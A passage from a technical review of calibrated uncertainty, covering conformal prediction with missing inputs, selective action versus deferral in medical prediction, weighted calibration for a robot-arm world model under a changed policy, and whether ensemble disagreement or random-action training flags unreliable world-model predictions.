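Baghi simulated this by making the choice of missing input depend increasingly on the label. One version of the calibration hid inputs by the same mechanism as in the test cases, and the other hid them at random from complete cases. With random hiding, coverage for the worst mask on CMU-MOSEI fell from 89% to 86% as the dependence grew, only about one point more than with the matching mechanism. On IEMOCAP, the difference between the two versions was small enough to be due to chance. Baghi attributes the small effect to the error scores depending only weakly on the label.

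Reweighting the calibration cases restored coverage. In the disease example, each severe case would get three times the weight of a mild one. This was possible in the experiment because Baghi had set the missingness mechanism. A hospital would have to estimate how often each test is missing for each diagnosis, which requires reliable diagnoses for patients who didn't have the test. The drop in coverage, which was small in the experiment, could also be larger in hospital data, where the label might affect both the mask and the errors much more strongly.

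### Whether the missing input would change the prediction

RouteCert stops requesting inputs when the labels for all the generated versions agree. *Missing Value Uncertainty*, by Burnett, Ganguli and colleagues, estimates the probability that the prediction would stay the same if the missing inputs were known. The paper calls this "hard confidence" and uses "soft confidence" for ordinary confidence, the probability that the prediction is right.

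The table compares the two for four patients whom a model currently predicts to have a disease. The second column shows how the probability of disease might change after a further test.

| Patient | Probability of disease after the test | Ordinary confidence | Hard confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% whatever the result | 80% | 100% |
| B | 95% with probability 0.8, otherwise 20% | 80% | 80% |
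| C | 55% whatever the result | 55% | 100% |
| D | 99% or 61%, equally likely | 80% | 100% |

A and B resemble the two patients without CSF results in the previous section. They have the same ordinary confidence, but the test could change only B's predicted diagnosis. C's diagnosis is very uncertain, but the test wouldn't help, so the system should refer C to a doctor or request something else. D shows a limitation of hard confidence. D's predicted diagnosis stays the same whatever the test result, but a doctor who treats only patients with at least a 90% probability of disease would still want the test. Hard confidence also ignores the cost of the test and the harm from a wrong diagnosis. Burnett and colleagues outline an extension for errors that differ in severity.

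Missing Value Calibration Error (MVCE) measures whether hard confidence is calibrated. The developer hides inputs in complete cases, sorts the cases into bins by hard confidence and calculates

$$\text{MVCE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{cons}(B_m) - \text{conf}_{\text{hard}}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $\text{cons}(B_m)$ is the share of cases in bin $m$ where the predictions from partial and complete inputs agree, and $\text{conf}_{\text{hard}}(B_m)$ is the bin's average hard confidence. The formula is that of ECE with agreement in place of accuracy. If a bin has an average hard confidence of 90% and the prediction stays the same in 80% of its cases, the gap is ten percentage points, regardless of how many predictions are right. A model that is always wrong could therefore have an MVCE of zero, so Burnett and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy and ECE as well.

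They compared ways to estimate hard confidence on photographs of faces with the top or bottom half hidden. The slowest method used an image generator to fill in the hidden half 30 times and classified each result. Their own method trains a second network to predict, from the visible half, the range of outputs that a classifier would give for the whole photograph. For recognizing blond hair, the image-generator method took 5,465 seconds and their own took 0.9 seconds. After a final adjustment to reduce MVCE, both had an MVCE of 0.6% on this task. Their method was worse at recognizing smiles, with an MVCE of 7.0% against 1.4% for the image-generator method, and an accuracy of 77.1% against 86.4%.

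Hard confidence also depends on why inputs are missing. In another experiment, Burnett and colleagues hid parts of maps from the video game StarCraft. When the test hid areas containing units more often than other areas, MVCE was 5.3% for a model trained with the same pattern, 8.6% for one trained with random hiding and 13.6% for one trained with the opposite pattern. Training with random hiding is therefore a reasonable compromise when the cause of missing data is unknown, but it can leave hard confidence poorly calibrated.

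### Controlling errors among the cases acted on

A doctor who acts on some predictions and defers others needs to know the error rate among those acted on, which ordinary conformal prediction doesn't control. Suppose prediction sets for 1,000 patients have 95% coverage, so 50 sets miss the true diagnosis, and the doctor acts on the 300 sets that contain a single diagnosis. If 40 of the 50 misses are among those 300, the doctor will be wrong in about 13% of the cases acted on.

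StratCP, the method in Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*, uses labelled calibration cases to decide which predictions are confident enough to act on. It keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong predictions among those selected, below a chosen limit such as 5%. It defers the other patients and gives them prediction sets. Because these patients tend to be harder to diagnose, StratCP calibrates their sets only on cases that it would also have deferred. Systems that request inputs need the same remedy, which is to calibrate on cases that went through the same selection.

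StratCP used microscope images to predict whether brain tumours had an IDH gene mutation. Of the tumours it selected as having the mutation, 4.6% did not have it, compared with 9.6% for standard conformal prediction. In a test with 39 eye conditions, both methods kept their error rates within the 5% limit, but StratCP selected an average of 119.2 patients for action, compared with 97.5 for the standard method.

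A limit on wrong predictions doesn't limit missed diagnoses. Even if 95% of the tumours selected as having the mutation really have it, many others with the mutation may still be deferred or selected as not having it. The reported tests also don't include missing inputs, which would require calibrating StratCP separately for each mask.

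## A robot world model under a changed policy

In Mittal and Gupta's robot-arm experiment, coverage fell from 90% to 55% when only the mix of movements changed, with the world model and physics kept the same. Reweighting the calibration errors restored coverage, although the weights were much easier to estimate in this experiment than they would be on a working robot.

### The model and its errors

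Mittal and Gupta used a released version of DINO-WM as the world model, without further training. A separate image network, DINOv2, turns each camera image into lists of numbers that describe small patches of it. DINO-WM predicts these numbers, rather than pixels, for the next image from two earlier images and the robot's movement. It makes four predictions per second.

The error of a prediction is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted numbers and those computed from the real next image. A prediction set contains everything within a certain radius of the prediction, so the radius corresponds to the margin of an interval.

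The data are 192 recorded transitions, each with images, a movement and the image that followed. They come from 15 episodes in which a Franka robot arm picked up, pushed or folded objects. The errors averaged 0.815 and ranged from 0.376 to 1.458. Larger movements had larger errors (correlation 0.80), so a policy that makes larger movements will have worse coverage unless the radius grows.

### Why the weights depend only on state and action

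Let $s$ be the state before the movement, $a$ the action and $y$ the outcome. Under the old policy, the probability of all three together is

$$P_{\text{old}}(s, a, y) = d_{\text{old}}(s)\ \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\ K(y \mid s, a).$$

Here $d_{\text{old}}(s)$ is how often the robot is in state $s$, $\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$ is how often it then chooses action $a$, and $K$ describes the physics. The new policy changes the first two factors but not $K$. Dividing the new probability by the old one therefore cancels $K$:

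$$w(s, a) = \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

Suppose the robot works at a cluttered table 20% of the time under the old policy and 40% under the new one. At that table, it moves fast 10% of the time under the old policy and 30% under the new one. A fast movement at the cluttered table then has a state term of 40/20 = 2, an action term of 30/10 = 3, and a weight of 2 × 3 = 6.

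The weight doesn't depend on the outcome $y$, so the system can calculate the weight before the robot moves. $K$ would not cancel if the gripper had worn out, or if the recorded actions depended on something the camera missed, as with the driver who braked for an unseen child. The ratio is undefined for an action that the old policy never took.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, worked out how to use such weights. Ordinary split conformal prediction gives each of the $n$ calibration errors an equal share of $1/(n+1)$. The remaining share belongs to the new case, whose error is unknown and therefore counts as infinite. The weighted version changes the shares to

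$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j + w_{\text{new}}}, \qquad p_{\text{new}} = \frac{w_{\text{new}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j + w_{\text{new}}}.$$

When the shares are added in order from the smallest error to the largest, the margin is the first error at which the total reaches $1-\alpha$. With the correct weights, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ on average over the new mix of cases. Multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change the margin.

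The earlier robot arm's new controller reversed a 90 to 10 mix of slow and fast movements. If 100 calibration movements follow the old mix, the 90 slow ones have a weight of 1/9 each and the 10 fast ones have a weight of 9 each, for a total of 100. A new fast movement adds 9, which brings the total to 109. The slow errors together then have a share of 9.2%, each fast error has 8.3%, and the infinite error has 8.3%. If every slow error is smaller than every fast one, the cumulative share reaches 90% only at the largest fast error, which becomes the margin for 90% coverage. For 95% coverage, the margin would be infinite.

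The example has 100 calibration cases, but the margin depends almost entirely on ten of them. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ when all the weights are the same. Here it is $100^2 / 811$, or about 12. Tibshirani and colleagues checked the formula by running ordinary conformal prediction, without any shift, on a calibration set cut down to the effective size. Coverage then varied between repetitions about as much as it did with the weights.

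Stratified calibration would also work in the slow-and-fast example, and it wouldn't require knowing the new policy. If slow and fast movements each have their own margin with 90% coverage, any mix of the two has 90% coverage. But real movements vary continuously in size, and a new policy can also change the mix within a stratum, for example by making the fast movements even faster. Weights can correct for changes within a stratum.

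### Known weights and medical treatments

Doctors face a similar problem when they predict how a patient would respond to a drug, because the recorded responses come only from patients who took it. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) weights each treated patient by $1/e(x)$, where $e(x)$ is the probability that a patient with characteristics $x$ gets the drug. Suppose a hospital has 100 younger and 100 older patients and treats 80 of the younger ones but only 20 of the older ones. Each treated younger patient gets a weight of 1.25 and each treated older patient gets a weight of 5, so each age group counts as 100 patients again. If patients with certain characteristics never get the drug, their prediction intervals are infinite.

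In a randomized trial, the researchers set these probabilities, so the coverage guarantee is exact. The action term would also be known for a robot that chooses its actions partly at random and logs their probabilities. In ordinary medical records, the probabilities have to be estimated. Lei and Candès prove that, with enough data, coverage is still approximately right if either these probabilities or the range of likely outcomes is estimated well. They also assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

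Keeping only the records that agree with the new policy can leave the old policy's mix of actions unchanged. Suppose the old policy chose slow and fast movements in a ratio of 90 to 10, and the new one chooses them equally often. If we draw an action from the new policy for each record and keep the records that match, we keep half of the slow movements and half of the fast ones, so the ratio is still 90 to 10. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) avoids this by drawing actions in proportion to the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) also calibrates only on records whose action matches the new policy's choice, then reweights them by the old policy's probabilities. A Franka movement is seven continuous numbers, so exact matches would almost never occur.

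### Estimating the weights with a classifier

When the two distributions are unknown, a classifier can estimate their ratio. The developer collects equal numbers of state-action pairs from both policies and trains the classifier to tell which policy each pair came from. If the classifier gives a probability $h$ that a pair came from the new policy, the estimated weight is $h/(1-h)$. In the slow-and-fast example, 90% of the fast movements in the combined data come from the new policy, so their weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9. Estimating the weights doesn't require any outcomes.

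Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each described by five variables. When they resampled the test cases to favour certain values, the coverage of ordinary 90% intervals fell to 82.2%. Coverage was 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights from either logistic regression, which had exactly the right form for the shift, or a random forest, which did not assume that form. However, some of the random forest's intervals were much longer.

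Estimated weights are never exactly right, but they are the correct weights for some other mix of cases. Suppose the new policy makes 90% fast movements, and the estimated weights correspond to 85%. The intervals then have at least 90% coverage for the 85% mix. Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, and here it is five percentage points. "The interval contains the outcome" is one such event, so coverage for the real policy is at least 85%. In general, if $Q$ is the intended mix and $\hat{Q}$ the one that the estimated weights imply,

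$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \alpha - \text{TV}(Q, \hat{Q}).$$

Lei and Candès had already proved a similar bound, with half the average error of the weights as the penalty. Mittal and Gupta add a bound based on the classifier's excess log loss $\Delta$, the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest possible. If the two policies supply equal amounts of data and the classifier's probabilities stay between $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$, coverage is at least

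$$1 - \alpha - \frac{\sqrt{2\Delta}}{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.05$, as in the experiment, limiting the penalty to five percentage points requires an excess loss of at most about 0.000003. A developer could rarely confirm that the excess loss is this small, because the lowest possible loss is usually unknown.

### Coverage as the movements get larger

To simulate a change of policy, Mittal and Gupta ranked the 192 transitions by the size of the movement. They then drew small movements more often for calibration and large ones more often for testing. At the strongest setting, the smallest movement was 20 times as likely as the largest to be drawn for calibration, and the reverse was true for testing. Each of the 50 repetitions used 500 calibration draws and 10,000 test draws.

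The target coverage in the table is 90%. The first column follows from the resampling formula. In the calibration draws, the share from the larger half of the movements is 100% minus the first-column value (18% in the last row).

| Larger half of movements, share of test draws | Ordinary calibration | True weights | Learned weights | Learned weights, clipped at 5 | Effective sample size, learned weights |
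|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 62% | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 73% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 82% | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

At the strongest shift, sets with an 80% coverage target had 31.6% coverage with ordinary calibration and 79.8% with learned weights. The estimated mix was within 0.9 percentage points of the intended one in total variation, which guarantees at least 89.1% coverage for the 90% sets. The bound based on the classifier's loss guarantees only 66.5%.

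The restored sets are larger. At the strongest shift, the average radius was 36% larger with learned weights (1.281) than with ordinary calibration (0.944). Mittal and Gupta instead compare 1.281 with the radius of 1.183 before any shift, which makes the increase look smaller.

Coverage also becomes less predictable. Mittal and Gupta report average coverage of 90.9%, and their confidence interval for that average implies a standard deviation of about five percentage points between repetitions, compared with about 1.5 without a shift. A developer has only one calibration set, and its coverage could easily be 86% or 96%. Raising the effective sample size from 73 back to 500 would take about 3,400 calibration draws. With fewer than about 180 draws, the 90% sets for the largest movements would be infinite, because those movements have a weight of 20 and the average calibration weight is about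 1.

Clipping, a common way to keep a few cases from dominating, caps the weights at a chosen maximum. At the strongest shift, a cap of five raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125 but lowered coverage to 83.8%. By the resampling formula, about 23% of the movements had true weights above five, and they made up about 53% of the test draws. Capping their weights calibrated the sets for a policy with smaller movements than the real one, and total variation from the intended mix rose to 18.7 percentage points.

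### Conditions that favoured the repair

No robot carried out a new policy in this experiment. Every test outcome was already in the recordings, so the outcome for a given state and action couldn't change. Every transition could appear under both policies, so the support was the same too. Under these conditions, the theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues guarantees the intended coverage with the true weights, so the experiment is more informative about how much a change of policy can reduce coverage. But the drop to 55% depends on a shift in movement size, which was closely related to the model's errors. Shifting the mix of transitions by something unrelated to the errors would hardly have changed coverage.

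The calibration and test draws also came from the same 192 transitions, so the results apply to further draws from this pool. New recordings could have different errors. Calibrating on some of the 15 episodes and testing on the others would have been more demanding.

The classifier's task was unusually easy. It received one number, the rank of the movement's size, and the resampling formula made the logarithm of the true weight a linear function of that number. Logistic regression assumes this form, and at the strongest shift it estimated a slope of 3.005 when the true slope was 3. A real change of policy could affect the images and all seven numbers that describe a movement, in ways no one has specified. The random forest result on wing noise shows that a classifier can work without assuming the right form, but that problem had only five variables. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes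 estimating such weights as a bottleneck for earlier methods when the set of possible actions is very large.

Even with perfect weights, coverage is 90% only on average over the new mix of movements. The radius hardly varies between movements, but the errors grow with movement size, so coverage is probably above 90% for small movements and below it for the largest ones. Mittal and Gupta don't report coverage by movement size. Dividing each error by the error expected for a movement of that size would let the radius grow with the movement, and might also make coverage less sensitive to the policy.

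### Estimating the state term

A developer who knows both policies can calculate the action term. If the new policy is a planner, the developer can run it on recorded states and see which actions it would output without moving the robot. The state term is harder to calculate because it depends on which states the new policy's actions lead to.

Suppose a robot reaches past a cup and knocks it over in 1% of slow movements and 10% of fast ones. Changing the policy from 90% slow movements to 90% fast ones raises the share of attempts in which the cup falls from 1.9% to 9.1%. States with a fallen cup should therefore have a weight of 9.1/1.9, or about 4.8, but to calculate this we need to know how often each kind of movement knocks the cup over, as well as the two policies. Mittal and Gupta didn't have to estimate a separate state term in their experiment, because each draw selected a state and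 an action together and the weight depended only on the movement's rank.

If a developer ran the new policy for a while to collect states for training the classifier, the camera would also record the outcomes, and the developer could calibrate on those directly. Estimating weights without outcomes saves a lot of work when a doctor has to diagnose each case, but it saves little here because a world model's outcomes are the next images.

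Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, estimate the state term from the old recordings alone. Their method relies on the fact that a state's weight must equal an average over the recorded transitions that led to it, where each transition counts as the previous state's weight times the action term. In 1,000 attempts under the old policy, the cup falls after 9 slow movements and 10 fast ones. If the robot always starts in the same state, that state has a weight of 1, and the weight of the fallen cup is

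$$\frac{9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} + 10 \times 9}{19} = \frac{91}{19} \approx 4.8.$$

When there are many states, they train a function to satisfy this condition everywhere. They developed the method to estimate a policy's average reward. It still requires old recordings of every state that the new policy can reach. Mittal and Gupta cite the method but don't test it on their world model.

### Predictions several steps ahead

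Mittal and Gupta's guarantee covers only single steps, but planning usually requires predictions more than a quarter of a second ahead. Coverage of 90% at each step does not give 90% coverage for a whole sequence. If misses at different steps were independent, all ten sets in a ten-step sequence would contain the truth only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the time.

To calibrate whole sequences, each sequence needs a weight, which is the product of its action terms if both policies start from the same states. These weights quickly become very uneven as sequences get longer. Suppose the old policy chooses slow and fast movements equally often and the new one chooses fast movements 90% of the time. Each fast step multiplies the weight by 1.8 and each slow step by 0.2. The average squared weight grows by a factor of 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64 per step, and the effective sample size shrinks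 by the same factor. After ten steps, or 2.5 seconds of robot movement, 10,000 recorded sequences have an effective sample size of about 71. After 20 steps, a single sequence may have most of the weight.

In *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023) used sequence weights to predict the total reward of a new policy in a simulated stock-ordering problem. They found that when sequences are long and the policies are very different, most weights are near zero and a few are enormous, so a network trained to predict them tends to output zero. Their simulated policies were fairly similar and differed mainly in how often they ordered at random. Even so, for a new policy that ordered at random 15% of the time instead of 40%, their formula allows weights of up to about 450 over 20 steps and 200,000 over 40.

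With 20 steps, a standard interval method with these weights kept its 90% coverage, but the intervals became wide when the policies differed. The standard method can only widen or narrow an interval around a fixed centre, which is based on the old policy's rewards. Foffano and colleagues calibrated the upper and lower ends separately, which let the interval move towards the new policy's rewards and made it shorter.

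For coverage averaged over the individual steps of a long run, the state term replaces the product of all the earlier action terms, so the weights don't have to grow with the length of the run. These weights don't guarantee that all the predictions in a sequence will be right.

### Planners that use the prediction sets

A planner may also use the prediction sets to choose its actions, for example by avoiding movements with uncertain results. Recalibration then changes the policy, which changes the errors, so the sets must be recalibrated again. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a circular dependence.

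*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) handles a policy change without estimating a density ratio. The controller runs in episodes, and each episode provides calibration data for the policy it used. Before the policy changes, the method adds an offset to the calibrated threshold to cover the largest change in error that the new policy could cause. If the threshold is 1.0 and the new policy can raise any error by at most 0.2, a threshold of 1.2 is safe. The developer must be able to justify the 0.2 limit, and a loose limit makes the controller more cautious than necessary.

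## World models given actions absent from their training data

Mittal and Gupta's new policy made only movements that could also appear in the calibration data, but a planner may choose actions absent from that data, such as a throw or a much faster push. For such actions, no calibration method can guarantee useful intervals without further assumptions, so researchers look for signs inside the model that a prediction is unreliable. Several of these signs rank errors well on familiar tasks, but there is much less evidence that they work for new actions, and hardly any that they are calibrated for them.

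### Why the recordings don't determine the outcome

Suppose a robot arm has pushed a cup thousands of times, at speeds up to 20 cm/s. One model predicts that the cup slides 0.2 cm for every cm/s of speed. Another makes the same predictions up to 20 cm/s, but predicts that above 30 cm/s the cup tips over and rolls away. The two models have the same error on every recorded push, so they have the same training loss, coverage and calibrated margin. At 40 cm/s, the first predicts a slide of 8 cm and the second a roll of perhaps 60 cm. More recordings of pushes at speeds up to 20 cm/s would not help us choose between them.

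We can calculate what a guarantee would cost here. Suppose that after a fast push the cup could stop anywhere from 0 to 100 cm away, and that we assume nothing about where. For each distance $y$ in that range, there is a possible world in which the cup stops at $y$ and all the slow pushes go exactly as recorded. A calibration method receives the same data in all these worlds, so it can't adapt its interval $C$ to the right one. To have 90% coverage in every world, the interval must include each $y$ with probability at least 90%. Its average length is then

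$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length of } C] = \int_0^{100} \mathbb{P}(y \in C)\,dy \ \ge\ 0.9 \times 100 = 90 \text{ cm}.$$

Weighted calibration gives an infinite interval, because no calibration case can supply the weight of an action that the old policy never took.

An estimated weight can hide this problem. The classifier's probabilities in the robot-arm experiment stayed between 5% and 95%, so no weight could exceed 0.95/0.05 = 19. Suppose a new policy throws objects 10% of the time and otherwise moves as before. With 500 calibration movements, each with a weight of 0.9, a throw would have 19/(450 + 19), or about 4%, of the total weight. The 90% margin would therefore be finite, even though it would be calculated entirely from movements that weren't throws.

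A developer can narrow the interval by assuming something about the physics or by recording some fast pushes. Nine fast pushes are enough for a finite 90% interval if they form their own stratum.

### Disagreement between models

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights. The networks all fit the training data, so they tend to make similar predictions where data are plentiful. Elsewhere the data constrain them less, so their different starting weights can lead to different predictions. The spread of the predictions therefore serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

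Suppose five networks predict how far the cup will slide. For a push at 20 cm/s, they predict 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.06 cm. At 40 cm/s, they predict 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 1.4 cm. The larger spread correctly indicates that the second push is unfamiliar.

The spread is only part of the error. If $\mu_m$ is the prediction of network $m$, $\bar\mu$ is the average of all $M$ predictions and $y$ is the outcome, then

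$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m - y)^2 = (\bar\mu - y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2.$$

The first term on the right is the error that the networks share. The last term is their disagreement, which we can calculate without knowing the outcome. If the cup rolls 60 cm, the shared term is $(8 - 60)^2 = 2{,}704$ and the disagreement is 2. The ensemble's spread of 1.4 cm indicates some uncertainty, but it is far smaller than the error of 52 cm.

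The networks might also have predicted 7.9, 8.0, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1 cm for the fast push. They have the same design and none of them has seen a cup tip over, so they may all continue the pattern from slow pushes in the same way. Different random starts don't add the missing examples. Networks that share an image encoder also can't use any detail that the encoder leaves out.

### The intervention gap

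A world model can predict the next state fairly accurately and still be wrong about what an action changes. Suppose a simulated runner is moving at 5.0 m/s, and one action would raise its speed to 5.1 m/s while another would lower it to 4.9 m/s. A model that swaps the two predictions is off by only about 4% on each, but a planner relying on it will choose the wrong action.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, a single-author preprint, measures this kind of error directly. Latent world models predict lists of numbers that represent a scene rather than the scene itself. If $q$ is a quantity that matters for the task, such as speed, the real result of taking action $a$ in state $x$ is

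$$(\mathcal{K}_a q)(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[q(X_{t+1}) \mid X_t = x,\ \text{do}(A_t = a)\bigr],$$

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the action. Running the world model with the same action gives a predicted counterpart. The intervention gap is the mismatch between the effects that actions really have on $q$ and the effects the model predicts.

The model's output is a list of numbers with no entry for speed, so Vakalis first trains a simple readout to estimate speed from the representations of real scenes. The test then has three steps:

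1. Check that the readout can estimate the current speed in scenes it hasn't seen.
2. Take different actions from the same starting state in the simulator, and check that the readout can detect their effects in the real end states.
3. Run the same actions through the world model for five steps, apply the readout to the predicted end states, and compare the effects with the real ones.

A model is scored on the third step only if it passes the first two, because otherwise a poor score could mean the readout failed.

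The score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as accurate as assuming the action has no effect. In the runner example, the real effects are +0.1 and −0.1 m/s, and the predicted effects are −0.1 and +0.1 m/s. The squared errors are four times as large as those from predicting no effect, so $R^2$ is 1 − 4 = −3.

Vakalis tested a simulated running cheetah and a simulated finger that spins an object on a hinge, and scored each model on 96 groups of test situations.

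| Task and model | Training runs | Current speed, $R^2$ | Effects read from real end states, $R^2$ | Effects predicted by the model, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel | 3 | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA | 5 | passed | about 0.39 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| Finger, LeWorldModel | 3 | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

In all 11 runs, the predicted end states gave worse estimates than the real end states. PreJEPA predicted almost no effect on the cheetah's speed, while LeWorldModel predicted effects that were 1.7 to 2.6 times too large and almost unrelated to the real ones. If predicted effects are $g$ times too large and uncorrelated with the real ones, $R^2$ is $-g^2$, which gives −2.9 to −6.8 here, close to the measured range.

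An ordinary check of LeWorldModel would probably have missed this, because the overall change the model predicted in the representation pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change (cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match). Errors in predicted reward can also be uninformative. Among five sizes of TD-MPC2, another model, the largest had the highest error on task quantities and the worst planning results, despite having one of the lowest reward errors.

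The cheetah scores for LeWorldModel call for some caution because the readout explained only 13% to 20% of the variation in the effects, even with the real end states. The readout was much better on the finger task, where only one of the three runs scored below zero. Vakalis also tested only one quantity per task, over five steps, and did not show that the gap caused any planner to fail.

These scores measure only accuracy, since the test doesn't collect uncertainty estimates from the models. The cheetah tests also used situations typical of a policy for the task, so they don't show how the models perform on actions far from the training data. But if a model can be this wrong about the effects of actions near its usual behaviour, we have little reason to trust its predictions for unfamiliar ones without a separate warning that they may be unreliable.

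### Disagreement near the training data and far from it

Vakalis tested one such warning, the disagreement between the five PreJEPA runs. With actions typical of the task policy, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the models' error, where 1 would mean it ranked the errors perfectly. The correlation was only 0.03 with random actions, indistinguishable from zero. A further experiment varied the starting situations and the actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either moved away from the policy's usual range.

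Once the actions became unusual, disagreement between the networks no longer showed which predictions had larger errors, and this is when a planner would need it most. Vakalis doesn't establish why. One possible explanation is that the networks all drifted towards familiar states and so agreed with each other. The predicted futures did move towards the training data and away from the real trajectories. Vakalis also cites work by Berger and colleagues in which disagreement could fall during a prediction while the physical error grew. The five PreJEPA runs also share an image encoder, so this ensemble is less varied than one with entirely separate networks.

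Adding a measure of distance from the training data seems a natural remedy. For PreJEPA, a score that weighted distance and disagreement equally raised the correlation by 0.02. Vakalis then applied the score unchanged to two other model families.

| Rank correlation with error | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Disagreement and distance | 0.756 | 0.388 |
| Distance alone | 0.521 | 0.140 |

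Distance made the ranking slightly worse in both. The correlation of 0.776 is much higher than the 0.03 for PreJEPA, but it covers familiar and unfamiliar cases together. Disagreement and error may both be larger for unfamiliar cases, which would produce a high overall correlation even if disagreement didn't distinguish the worst unfamiliar cases from the rest.

The PreJEPA correlations also use the overall error in the representation. The LeWorldModel results show that this error can look acceptable even when the model predicts the effect of an action wrongly, so we don't know whether disagreement would have identified those wrong predictions. Vakalis says explicitly that these results don't calibrate epistemic uncertainty.

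### Training with random actions

Another approach is to put more actions inside the support before training. In the single-author preprint *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh (2026) does this by mixing random actions into expert demonstrations. If the random share is $r$, an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s) = (1 - r)\,\pi_{\text{expert}}(a \mid s) + r\,\zeta(a),$$

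where $\pi_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's policy and $\zeta$ chooses at random. Suppose there are four possible actions and the expert always takes the same one in a certain state. With $r$ = 0, the data never contain the other three. With $r$ = 1%, each of them has a probability of 0.25%, so 10,000 visits to the state give about 25 examples of each. The random choices are also independent of the expert's hidden reasons for acting. This addresses the problem of the driver who braked for a child the camera had missed.

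Ghosh tested world models on simulated tasks with several agents: opening two doors in order (Two-Door), passing each other in a corridor with a small bay where one agent can wait (Give-Way), and reaching goals without colliding (Navigation). Under an adversarial policy unlike the demonstrations, models trained on data with more random actions had lower errors, by up to a factor of 100 on Navigation. The proposed model uses a graph of causes and effects estimated from the data, but a model without the graph generally did as well with the same data. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from the variety of actions.

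Ghosh froze each trained world model and trained a second network to predict the distribution of the world model's errors. The width of this distribution is the model's uncertainty about each part of the next state. Ghosh then compared the width for one unfamiliar transition per environment with the width for one familiar transition.

A baseline called C-VAE, which generates its own distribution of next states, had a median ratio of 0.98. Its widths were about 0.9 on a normalized scale in both cases, so it was very uncertain about everything and gave no sign that a transition was new. For the proposed model, the ratio depended on the training data:

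| Random share of training actions | Width for the unfamiliar transition, relative to the familiar one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 99% | 1.0 |

These figures combine Two-Door and Give-Way. A ratio near 1 means something different here than for C-VAE, because with 99% random actions, the training data may have included enough transitions like the "unfamiliar" one to make it familiar. Extra uncertainty would then be unnecessary. The ratio alone doesn't show whether this happened or the model failed to detect that the transition was new.

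The pattern doesn't hold for every model either. A version of the model with memory showed the opposite trend, and the model without a graph showed no steady trend. The ratio also depends on the model's uncertainty about familiar transitions. On Two-Door with a full view of the room, more training data raised the proposed model's ratio from 1.25 to 3.34 by reducing that uncertainty.

A ratio of widths doesn't measure calibration, although Ghosh describes the uncertainty as calibrated. If the width doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 on an unusual transition while the typical error rises from 0.05 to 0.50, the uncertainty has increased as it should, but the new width is still five times too small. Measuring coverage would require many unfamiliar transitions, and this comparison uses one per environment.

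Random actions also can't produce every state. Agents that act almost entirely at random rarely cooperate, and Ghosh notes that this can remove the behaviour a model needs to learn from. In one Give-Way test, the proposed model trained with 99% random actions had errors 49 times as large inside the waiting bay as elsewhere. When Ghosh rotated, mirrored or stretched the Two-Door room, models trained with more random actions transferred worse. Their median error rose from 1.9 times that in the original room with 1% random actions to 5.3 times with 99%. Part of this increase may come from lower errors in the original room, but the random actions didn't prepare the models for positions outside it.

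### Uncertainty that depends on the lidar

Ghosh also reports that lidar readings accounted for most of the extra uncertainty about unfamiliar transitions on Navigation, where the agents' state includes many lidar distances as well as positions and goals. With lidar included, the widths were mildly larger for unfamiliar transitions than for familiar ones. When Ghosh removed the lidar readings and trained new models on the rest of the state, the widths for unfamiliar transitions were the same as for familiar ones or smaller. This held with two, three and four agents.

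The finding doesn't apply to the fall from 3.1 to 1.0, which comes from the other two tasks. It is also indirect, because it comes from comparing models trained with lidar to separate models trained without it. The plots for the models trained with lidar leave out the lidar readings, so they don't show the widening on those readings.

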